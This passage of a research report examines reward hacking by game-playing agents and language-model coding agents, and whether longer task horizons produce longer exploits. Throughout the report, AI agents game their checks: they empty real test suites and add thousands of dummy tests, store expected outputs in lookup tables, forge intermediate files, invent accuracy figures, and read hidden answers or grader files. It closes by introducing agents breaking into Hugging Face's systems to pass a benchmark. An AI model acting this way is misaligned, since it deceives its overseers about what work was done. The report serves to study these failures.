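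EleutherAI's results show that rewarding an exploit is not always enough to teach it, even when the model has more than one attempt. They are not a failed replication of the test-writing experiment, because EleutherAI's tasks did not reproduce that experiment's two-step design. The Gemini agents could learn their exploits more easily, because even a slightly narrower set of tests or a slightly slanted summary could earn more reward.

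## Exploits found by game-playing agents

In the gridworld and the two Gemini experiments, the researchers knew before training what the exploit would look like. Game-playing agents have also found exploits that nobody planted, and the best-known of these needs almost no preparation.

### The CoastRunners boat

The circling boat mentioned earlier comes from CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how an RL agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after the boat knocked them over. The agent circled there, timing each lap to hit the targets as they came back. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

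Each lap earns reward by itself, so the only preparation the exploit needs is the drive to the lagoon, and a boat that started there would need none. The exploit doesn't depend on a long optimization horizon either, because the next target is always close. If the game had given a large bonus for finishing, a longer horizon would have made circling less attractive.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, without discounting, a potential-based reward has this form:

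reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Here Φ is a fixed number for each position, such as the distance covered along the course. A boat that returns to its starting point gains and loses equal amounts, so a lap of the lagoon would earn nothing.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team receives any reward. After that, the hiders receive a reward of 1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers receive the opposite. Neither team is rewarded for moving boxes or ramps, but both learned to use them.

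| Stage | What the agents do | Total episodes when it emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders drag boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | A seeker drags a ramp to the fort, climbs it and jumps in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area, lock them and build the fort far away | About 110 million |
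| Box surfing | A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs onto the box, rides it to the fort and jumps in | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the ramps and spare boxes before building the fort | Later, in response to surfing |

The counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues say that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence.

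Every stage after the first passes the removal test. For example, a seeker has to bring a box to the ramp at the edge of the play area, because the ramp is useless there without a box and the box is too high to climb without a ramp. But most of these strategies are not exploits, since building a fort and climbing into one are competent play in a game that provides boxes and ramps.

Box surfing, by contrast, relies on a flaw in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it stands on a box and grips it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues would like future environments to prevent surfing and other unwanted behaviours, such as hiders escaping from the play area behind a shield of boxes. Packt Hub, a technology news site, describes two more abuses of the physics. Hiders forced ramps out of the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards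 by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The launch helps seekers almost at once, whereas removing a ramp prepares hiders for the later search.

Whether a strategy counts as competence or an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues present this as a surprising success, since it didn't break the rules or abuse the game's physics, but a designer who needed the large fort would call it a multi-step exploit.

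In all these games, agents gave up little or no reward by preparing. Hiders earn nothing during the first 96 steps whatever they do, and seekers facing a sealed fort lose 1 at each step whether they search for a way in or fetch a box. This is the intermediate case that Filan raised with Lindner, without even the small step penalty of Camera Dropbox, and ordinary RL can still teach the preparation. A hard window of 20 steps would put all reward out of range of actions in the first 77 steps, so the agents would have no incentive to start a fort early. The window would discourage competent preparation as much as harmful preparation.

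Episodes were just as long at the first stage as at the fifth, so the optimization horizon was long enough for box surfing hundreds of millions of episodes before any seeker learned it. Seekers learned it late because they had little reason to surf until hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. The training setup also mattered. All three runs with the full range of random layouts reached six stages, but settings without walls produced only two or four, and training with small batches never converged.

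### Q*bert and evolution strategies

Baker and colleagues used a learning method that estimates which actions led to later rewards. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found exploits in Atari games without estimating this. They used an evolution strategy, which makes many slightly altered copies of a neural network, runs each copy for one episode and ranks the copies by total score. Each round tested 798 copies and blended the best 50 into the next network. The method has no discount, so a point at the end of an episode of up to 25,000 steps counts as much as a point at the beginning.

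In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms while being chased by enemies. One trained agent finished the first level and then jumped between platforms seemingly at random. For reasons unknown to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the game did not advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

This sequence is long, but nobody knows how many of its steps were necessary. Finishing the first level probably was, since the bug appeared where the next level should have begun. Finding out which jumps were necessary would require replacing them one at a time and checking whether the platforms still blinked. The exploit was also unreliable. With slightly different starting conditions, the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 evaluation games. The other eight raised its average to about 263,000 points, while the other two training runs with the same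 settings averaged about 17,000 and 5,000.

The researchers found a second Q*bert exploit that is easier to analyse. The agent waits until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life but earns enough points to gain another, and it repeats the cycle. That extra life is all that one cycle contributes to the next. Within each cycle, the agent must both wait and jump, because if it jumps with no enemy nearby, it just loses a life.

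Episode length matters here. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let an episode continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. If the episode had ended at the first death, an agent could have used this trick only once. The researchers didn't run that comparison, though, and most of their results show that a long horizon guarantees little. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out. Those agents never learned to surface for air, although they too were trained on the score of the whole episode.

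### Language models with access to the game's files

A language model playing a game can have access to more than the game's controls. In a 2025 chess study from Palisade Research, some reasoning models altered the state of the game instead of winning on the board. This is a preparatory step, because the model still has to continue play from the altered position to win. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that the chess study covered a single game and used a language model to judge the records of play, a method that can be unreliable.

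A larger test uses games in which a program can detect exploits automatically. In its 21 text games, including Wordle, Battleship and several negotiations, the player has access to a simulated file system containing planted exploits. The twelve models tested include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A run of three games counts as a hack if the model uses a planted exploit in any of them.

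| Planted exploit | What the model has to do | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Find the file with the answer, then submit the answer | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Faulty rule | Notice a move that the game wrongly accepts, then use it | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | Find them, then play accordingly | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Editing the opponent's instructions | Write text that the opponent will see on later turns | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

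Averaged over the four types, rates ran from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Most of these exploits are short. Opening the answer file earns nothing until the model submits the answer, so by the removal test this is a two-step exploit, preceded by some searching. The program flags only the first step, however, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity. The faulty rules differ between games. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks one at a time, the game accepts a larger disk on top of a smaller one, and a model can use this repeatedly as a single-step exploit. In Wordle, the game fills out a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word, so a model can use a short guess to prepare a better one.

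Editing the opponent's instructions is the clearest case of preparation, and models did it least. Seven of the twelve models never did it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of the average. The files to read and the files to edit were in the same folder in the same eight games, so difficulty finding them can't explain why models edited less often than they read. But a model may have avoided editing because it looks more like cheating or because the benefit was less obvious, so the lower rate doesn't show that models had trouble planning ahead.

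The prompts also told the models that file operations would not count as turns in the game, and the standard version urged them to win in as few turns as possible. As in hide-and-seek, the models lost nothing by preparing first.

Roth and colleagues varied how much searching an exploit required. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the location of the Wordle answer. At the hardest, the researchers encrypted the file and buried it among decoys. Hack rates fell as the search got harder. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked every time at the easiest level and never at any other. Longer searches therefore discouraged exploits, but the harder levels also hid the opportunity better, so some models may not have found it.

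Another experiment made the games harder, and hack rates rose for most models and games. Going from three disks to seven in the Tower of Hanoi raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127, while cutting Wordle from six guesses to two makes the game shorter. Hacking tended to increase in both, so difficulty explains the increase better than task length does.

The researchers also had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier ones. Models often first hacked only after several games, then almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call this addictive and take it as evidence of intent. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that a model that has found the answer file can use its memory to find it again, so an exploit that took several steps to discover may take only one or two to repeat.

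These experiments measure how often already trained models find and use an available exploit. None of them varied how far ahead a model planned or how many later rewards counted in its training.

### Gridworlds as text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested both finished models and models they trained themselves. They converted a 2017 collection of small gridworlds into text and gave each agent at most 50 steps. One gridworld, Boat Race, resembles CoastRunners. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures its progress around the track.

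GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the task, ended up stepping onto an arrow tile and back. This two-move loop is even shorter than the CoastRunners one, and neither move sets up a larger reward later. In one published episode, the loop began after step 36, and the model continued even though its reasoning described the back-and-forth movement. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove complete laps instead.

GPT-5-mini's behaviour may not be reward hacking, however. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but it didn't state the goal or what earned reward. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. Not knowing the task therefore explains part of the failure, but even with this instruction, the model did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without it.

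The training experiments are more relevant to horizon. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using RL. The method compared whole episodes by their total reward, so the optimization horizon covered all 50 steps. In Boat Race, all four models settled on the two-tile loop. The two largest earned about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near zero, although the researchers stopped the 14-billion-parameter run before it fully converged.

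Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 points of visible reward by driving laps, and the loop earned no more than that. The trained models adopted the loop because they found it first and never tried a full lap. Similarly, in a world where the agent has to cross an island to reach a goal, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. This ended the episode early and avoided further step penalties, but they missed the much larger reward at the goal. In these cases a full-episode horizon led to very short-sighted behaviour, as it had for the submarine in Seaquest.

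Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix this by letting the models see their last ten moves instead of two, prompting them to explore, and using a training method that gives separate credit to individual steps. None of these changes worked in the worlds where they tried them. Every episode had a 50-step limit, so this study doesn't vary the horizon either.

### Which exploits people write down

People retell the stories of the boat and the surfing seekers because they are funny and surprising. They rarely talk about an agent that trains for a month and finds no exploit. If we judged from the stories alone, we would overestimate how often agents find elaborate exploits. We also couldn't tell whether a long horizon makes such exploits more likely, because nobody has counted the long-horizon agents that found none.

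The original reports sometimes include cases in which an exploit did not appear. In their main comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents with their evolution strategy three times on each of eight games, and only one of the 24 runs reached the enormous Q*bert score. Baker and colleagues published the settings in which fewer stages of strategy emerged. EleutherAI has reported difficulty getting models to learn reward hacking through RL, even with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. It suspects that the choice of model matters. When it trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the hacking to new problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

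The collections can also be biased against long exploits. The Q*bert bug was easy to notice because it produced an absurd score. If an agent spent fifty steps preparing something that raised its score by 3 per cent, its designers might take this for better play. Long exploits could be missing from the collections because they are rare, or because people fail to recognise them.

Researchers who plant an exploit avoid part of this problem, because they can count every run in which a model ignored it. But they can plant only exploits they have thought of. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage of their game, so they would not have known to test for box surfing.

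## Exploits in longer tool-use and coding tasks

Most exploits that language models found in text games needed only a step or two. Three benchmarks from 2026 give models longer work, from a few linked data-processing tasks to software projects with time limits of up to ten hours, and the papers on all three report cheating. Longer tasks might lead agents to longer exploits, in which early preparation makes a much later gain possible, or they might just give agents more chances, or more reason, to use short ones. Only longer exploits would support the idea that multi-step exploits become available as task horizons grow.

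### Chains of linked tasks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in a closed computer environment where they could run commands, write Python and edit files. The tasks fall into four families: building a small machine-learning pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps. An agent can do a step as a separate task or work through a chain in which later tasks use files from earlier ones. Chains have up to seven tasks, and Thaman treats their length as a stand-in for horizon.

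A grading program outside the agent's environment recomputes the correct answers. A separate set of rules searches the record of commands for exploits, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. The rules also flag exploit attempts that earn no reward. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

These exploits can be short. In one of the log tasks, the agent receives a 50-megabyte service log and has to list the requests that meet certain conditions. Solving the task as intended takes about eight tool calls to read the log, filter it, remove duplicates and write the answer. In one run, OpenAI's o3 used two calls to list the task folder, where it noticed the grader's index file, and copy the answer from that file.

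The exploit barely passes the removal test, because o3 had to find the file before copying it, and finding it earned no reward. But the exploit is much shorter than the honest route, whereas in Camera Dropbox the exploit was longer. A window of two to seven steps would therefore include the exploit's reward but not the honest route's.

Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose the agent received a reward of 1 during training for a correct answer to the log task, and no other guidance.

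| Discount factor | Shortcut, paid at step 2 | Honest route, paid at step 8 | Shortcut's relative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.06 times |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 64 times |

The shorter the optimization horizon, the more training would favour the shortcut. Nobody trained the 13 models on this task, so the table describes only the incentive. Still, it shows that more cheating on long tasks doesn't have to come from long horizons, because even a very short-sighted agent has reason to cheat when the honest route is long and the exploit is short.

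Other exploits in the benchmark look more like preparation. The most common type, at 31 per cent of the total, is "sequence manipulation", which includes forging an intermediate file to skip the work behind it. A forged file only helps if a later task accepts it, but in the chains the grader recomputes the intermediate results and rejects forgeries that don't match, so many of these cases may be failed attempts. In another example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped training a model, made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed the automatic checks that the agent could read, but failed when the grader recomputed the figures.

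Thaman reports that, among models that expose their reasoning, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit rationale. The published excerpts of this reasoning illustrate the types of exploit, but we can't use them as evidence of what a model had planned before it began, because the appendix that contains them calls them "synthetic reconstructions", although the main text describes them as verbatim.

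### A jump at the fifth task

Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The rate rose sharply to an average of 8.1 per cent at five tasks, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven.

Thaman attributes the jump to the content of the fifth task. In the first four, agents can check their own work, for example by counting records or comparing a file with the required format. In the fifth, the grader uses something agents can't see for the first time, such as a hidden portion of the data. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work is good enough has more reason to look for another way to pass. If this is right, moving the hidden check to the second task should make the jump occur there instead, but Thaman doesn't report such an experiment.

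A longer chain also gives an agent more chances to cheat. If every task carried the same 1.7 per cent chance of an exploit, about 3 per cent of two-task chains, 8 per cent of five-task chains and 11 per cent of seven-task chains would contain at least one. The rate would more than triple from two tasks to seven, even if no exploit became longer. But the rise would be smooth, with no jump at five tasks and no plateau afterwards.

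Some of Thaman's evidence fits this simpler account better. In a second set of chains, made from small tasks such as checking dates and comparing version numbers, exploit rates followed the same general trend and reached 2.3 per cent at length five. These chains don't have the special fifth step, so hidden checks can't explain the increase.

The sample is too small to decide between the two. Each model attempted five chains of each length, or 65 per length across the 13 models. A rate of 8.1 per cent would be just over five chains. Thaman says the jump appears in all four families, but five or six exploits would mean only one or two per family.

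### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The most informative comparison in the benchmark is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek refined V3 mainly by having it imitate good examples, and refined R1-Zero with RL. Their exploit rates differ greatly in every family.

| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
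| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log investigation | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Speeding up a program | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Reconstructing data | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |

These percentages are too precise for the stated sample. Each model attempted ten instances of each family, so one exploit should give a rate of 10 per cent. Even counting each of the six steps separately gives only 60 observations, so one exploit would be 1.7 per cent. A rate that rounds to 0.4 per cent requires at least 223 observations. R1-Zero's figures don't fit 60 observations either, since seven exploits would be 11.7 per cent and eight would be 13.3 per cent.

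The published confidence intervals are about as wide as 275 observations per model would produce, the total of 240 separate steps and 35 chains. But one exploit in 275 is 0.4 per cent and two are 0.7 per cent, so V3's overall rate of 0.6 per cent matches neither. The percentages may be weighted averages, or Thaman may have run more tests than the paper states. With 275 observations per model, the comparison would be roughly two exploits against 38, a difference far too large to be chance. With only 40 task instances per model, it would be none against five or six, which is much weaker evidence.

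If the gap is real, something in R1-Zero's training made it more likely to cheat. Thaman notes that the two models differ in their whole refinement process, not only in the use of RL. The same pattern appears at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for its reasoning model o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.8 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit the pattern only if the older 3.7 is classified as the more reasoning-focused model. Greater ability alone doesn't explain the results, because Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits even though it completed the most tasks of all 13 models, with o3 close behind.

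None of these results isolates the effect of the optimization horizon, which would require two RL-trained models whose training counted rewards over different numbers of later steps. Comparing V3 and R1-Zero shows that further training can change how often a model exploits a task, but it doesn't show whether counting rewards over more steps would teach a model longer exploits.

### The same shortcuts on harder tasks

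Thaman also gave the models harder versions of each task, with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and additional hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Thaman deliberately kept the available exploits the same.

All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent and o3's from 11.8 to 19.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's from zero to 1.2, although these two increases are too small to mean much on their own.

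Thaman argues that an exploit becomes attractive when honest work gets hard enough in comparison. In the log task, o3's shortcut saved about six calls. If the honest route doubled to 16 calls, the same shortcut would save 14, giving an agent more reason to take it even if its foresight hadn't improved. This explanation also fits Roth and colleagues' text games, where hacking tended to increase in a version of Wordle that was harder but shorter.

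It could account for part of the chain results too, since the fifth task is harder to complete with confidence than the first four. But the harder versions changed several things at once, so time pressure or additional decoy files might matter more than the number of calls.

Agents exploit tasks less when they have far fewer shortcuts, even if the tasks stay the same length. Thaman removed files that gave away answers, checked intermediate steps and protected the grading programs. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed. However, the 13 models' published rates average only 4.6 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain why the starting figure is higher.

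### Larger programs and the gap between test scores

*SpecBench* measures something different from a record of suspicious commands. Its 30 tasks ask coding agents to build entire programs, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Held-out tests then combine the same features in the ways the specification describes. The measure of reward hacking is

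gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In one run, an agent building a database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. It had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each worked alone, but queries that needed all three failed.

The gap tends to grow with program size. The researchers fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The abstract gives 28 points and leaves out the percentile, so it seems to describe typical runs. The paper reports that the average gap also grows but doesn't give a rate. The reported R² is 0.21, so code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions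 under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those over 25,000.

Larger programs also have fewer tests per line of code. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, but the long reference solutions contain about nine times as much code, so the number of tests per thousand lines drops from roughly ten to about one. More code goes unchecked on the larger tasks, so we would expect larger gaps there even if the agents worked the same way on both.

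One of the widest gaps between visible and held-out test scores came from an agent that was clearly cheating. Asked to build a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex used an existing compiler to work out the expected results of the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The program it wrote looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

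Like the street cleaner's puffed-up bags, the table consists of many small exploits. If we remove one entry, the agent fails the test that entry answers, but the other entries still work. A longer list of tests would make the table longer without requiring more foresight.

Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. The researchers inspected a range of programs, and most failures were like the database's, with features that didn't work together or unusual cases that the agent hadn't handled. They say the database agent was not deliberately reward hacking. Its program does meet a loose definition of an exploit, since it earned a high score for something the designer wouldn't want, but an honest programmer who ran out of time could have produced the same program.

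Another compiler gives an idea of how large a gap can be without any attempt to exploit the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests, and nobody had optimized it for the benchmark. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it compiled instead of rejecting. *SpecBench* presents this as evidence that reward hacking also occurs in human-guided work. It is at least as good an illustration of unfinished work, because the tests that guided the project contained only valid programs.

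The measure can also miss failures. A program that doesn't run fails both sets of tests and so has a gap of zero, as some compilers in the study did. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the agent did the job or that it cheated.

When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the database task's gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work but hadn't known it was missing. But on the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and the researchers concluded that some combinations were simply hard to get right.

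### More attempts at the same program

*SpecBench* found smaller gaps in more capable models, the reverse of what we might expect if longer planning made exploitation worse. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker ones, as measured by a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, did much worse on the held-out tests. This makes sense if the gap mostly reflects programs whose parts don't fit together, because stronger models are better at designing large programs. The result is weak evidence about which models would be better at an elaborate exploit.

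The researchers also tested whether a longer search would close the gap. In their set-up, an outer program repeatedly prompts the agent to improve its code and uses the visible score to decide which version to build on. The gap didn't disappear as the search continued, and it often grew among the worst runs. The search that found the lookup-table compiler had earlier produced a genuine compiler, with 7,900 lines of code, that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The outer program selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

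An earlier study by the same team, in the paper's appendix, gives clearer figures for code that runs on graphics processors. The agents tried to speed up small pieces of code, and the researchers then checked whether a complete training job ran faster. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that really improved by 26.4 percentage points after ten rounds and by 57.8 points after 100.

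A hundred rounds of search don't require a long plan. The search loop keeps whichever version scores well, much as the evolution strategies did in the Atari games. According to the earlier study, a single edit can introduce an exploit, and later rounds can then build on it. More rounds increase the chance of finding such an edit, but they aren't evidence that the agent anticipated the exploit several steps earlier.

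### Attempts of thirty steps or more

Of the three benchmarks, *SWE-Marathon* comes closest to documenting long exploits. It has 20 software projects, such as rebuilding the Kubernetes server-management system in another programming language or cloning a chat service. Each would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and agents get two to ten hours. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on every task, or 1,300 runs in all. Every combination solved less than 30 per cent.

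The researchers then audited every run with the help of a language model, which rated how suspicious the agent's actions were. In 179 runs, or 13.8 per cent, the agent at least began what looked like an exploit. In 132 runs, or 10.2 per cent, it submitted work containing a deliberate attempt to bypass the checks. None of those submissions earned reward.

The audit behind that last figure can find only exploits that leave traces, and the researchers don't know how many it misses. A successful exploit that looked like honest work would count as an honest success. The result therefore shows only that the defences stopped every bypass the researchers recognised.

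Some agents replaced or emptied the real tests, swapped out the scoring tools, or faked the reported results. Others returned stored answers or secretly passed the work to an existing program that the rules had forbidden.

One attempt on the Kubernetes task comes close to a true multi-step exploit. To pass, a submission had to complete at least 3,000 tests with no failures. The agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, arranged for the real tests to be emptied when scoring began and added 3,005 dummy tests that would always pass. Both changes were necessary, because emptying the real tests alone would have left too few tests, and the real tests would still have failed if the agent had only added dummies. Neither change would have earned anything until scoring, so the plan passes the removal test. However, all-or-nothing scoring makes that test easier to pass, since every part of an honest solution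 is just as necessary.

Several attempts, including some of this type, took 30 to 40 steps or more. In the Kubernetes run, though, the agent worked on the task for about 25 steps before it decided that doing it honestly was infeasible and turned to exploiting the tests. If that run is typical, the agent spends much of the reported length discovering how hard the task is, and the exploit that follows is shorter.

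Other agents began using exploits much later. On a C compiler task, GPT-5.5 worked for more than 500 steps before it began writing out the expected results of the visible tests. After more than 1,500 steps on a WebAssembly interpreter, Gemini 3.5 Flash decided to recognise particular test files instead of checking them properly. The tasks were long enough for both agents to do a lot of honest work before they reached the difficult parts and turned to exploits.

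Runs with an attempted exploit also used only 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as honest runs on the same task. This ratio compares whole runs and doesn't isolate the length of the exploit, since an agent that gives up on a ten-hour project and submits a bypass will use fewer tokens. Still, the agents were mostly looking for an easier way to finish, and the ratio shows that, unlike the agent in Camera Dropbox, they weren't doing extra work now for a larger reward later.

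The differences between models are much larger than any effect of length that these studies could show.

| Model | Runs | Attempted an exploit | Submitted a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
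| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

All the models had the same 20 tasks and time limits, so task length can't explain why GPT-5.5 submitted 52 bypasses and Claude Opus 4.7 only one. GPT-5.5 went through with nearly every exploit it began, while the two Claude models abandoned most of theirs. The agent program used to run the model may also matter. On ten of the tasks, cheating accounted for 57 per cent of GPT-5.5's failed runs with one program and 24 per cent with another.

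*SWE-Marathon* argues that long tasks make reward hacking harder to prevent, because agents have hours to inspect their surroundings and the checks have more points of attack. Both reasons are sensible, but the benchmark has no short tasks for comparison, so its results don't show how much either one adds to the difficulty.

### When cheating changes the measured length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into the same problem. It summarises a model's ability with a "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is measured by the time people would need. It doesn't describe how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR's horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead the model plans, so in this report's terms it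 is a task length.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. The resulting time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
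| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest of the three estimates is about 24 times the smallest, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a reliable measure of what the model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the result from the usual method as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That result may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

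GPT-5.6 Sol must have cheated in every attempt at several of the most informative long tasks, because leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for them. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites a METR finding that 16 per cent of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. These observations fit with cheating increasing with task length, but METR's long tasks are also its difficult ones. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

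One of its examples does involve preparation. GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Those submissions didn't need to score well themselves, because the information could help with later ones. This is closer to blocking the camera than to copying an answer file. In another case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, much like o3's shortcut in the log task. METR doesn't report how often each kind of exploit occurred, or whether the first was more common on longer tasks.

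### Task length is not foresight

In each of these studies, something else changed along with task length, and none of them varied the agent's foresight.

| Comparison | What increased | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | Number of linked tasks | More chances to cheat, and hidden checks from the fifth task |
| Harder versions of the same tasks | Honest work per task | Tighter limits, decoys and more hidden checks |
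| Larger programs | Lines of code | Fewer visible tests per line and more parts that must work together |
| More rounds of search | Number of versions tried | More selection by visible score |

The multi-hour projects and METR's evaluation don't appear in the table because neither reports exploit rates for short and long tasks side by side.

More opportunities, weaker checks and harder honest work could each increase cheating, even in an agent that never thinks beyond its next command. But the results don't rule out an effect of foresight. Planning further ahead might explain the few exploits that involved real preparation, such as the Kubernetes attempt or GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions. The published rates combine those few with a much larger number of shortcuts, stored answers and unfinished programs.

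A better experiment would keep the intended task the same and change only the number of preparatory steps that the exploit requires. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the gridworld by varying the number of boxes needed to hide the hole. In a coding task, a researcher could set up one environment where a single edit defeats the tests and another where the agent has to make three edits, each useless without the others. If agents with more foresight had an advantage only in the second environment, task difficulty could not explain the advantage.

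Recording when an agent starts preparing an exploit would also help. In the three long runs described above, the agents turned to exploits after about 25, 500 and 1,500 steps, when the honest work had become difficult. That looks more like a reaction to an obstacle than a plan made at the start. Starting to prepare an exploit while the honest work was still going well would be stronger evidence of foresight, but none of these benchmarks reports how often agents do this.

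## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to get a passing score on a benchmark. Investigators examined the agents' messages and written reasoning, so we know more about when and why they began each stage of the attack than we do about the agents in the coding benchmarks.

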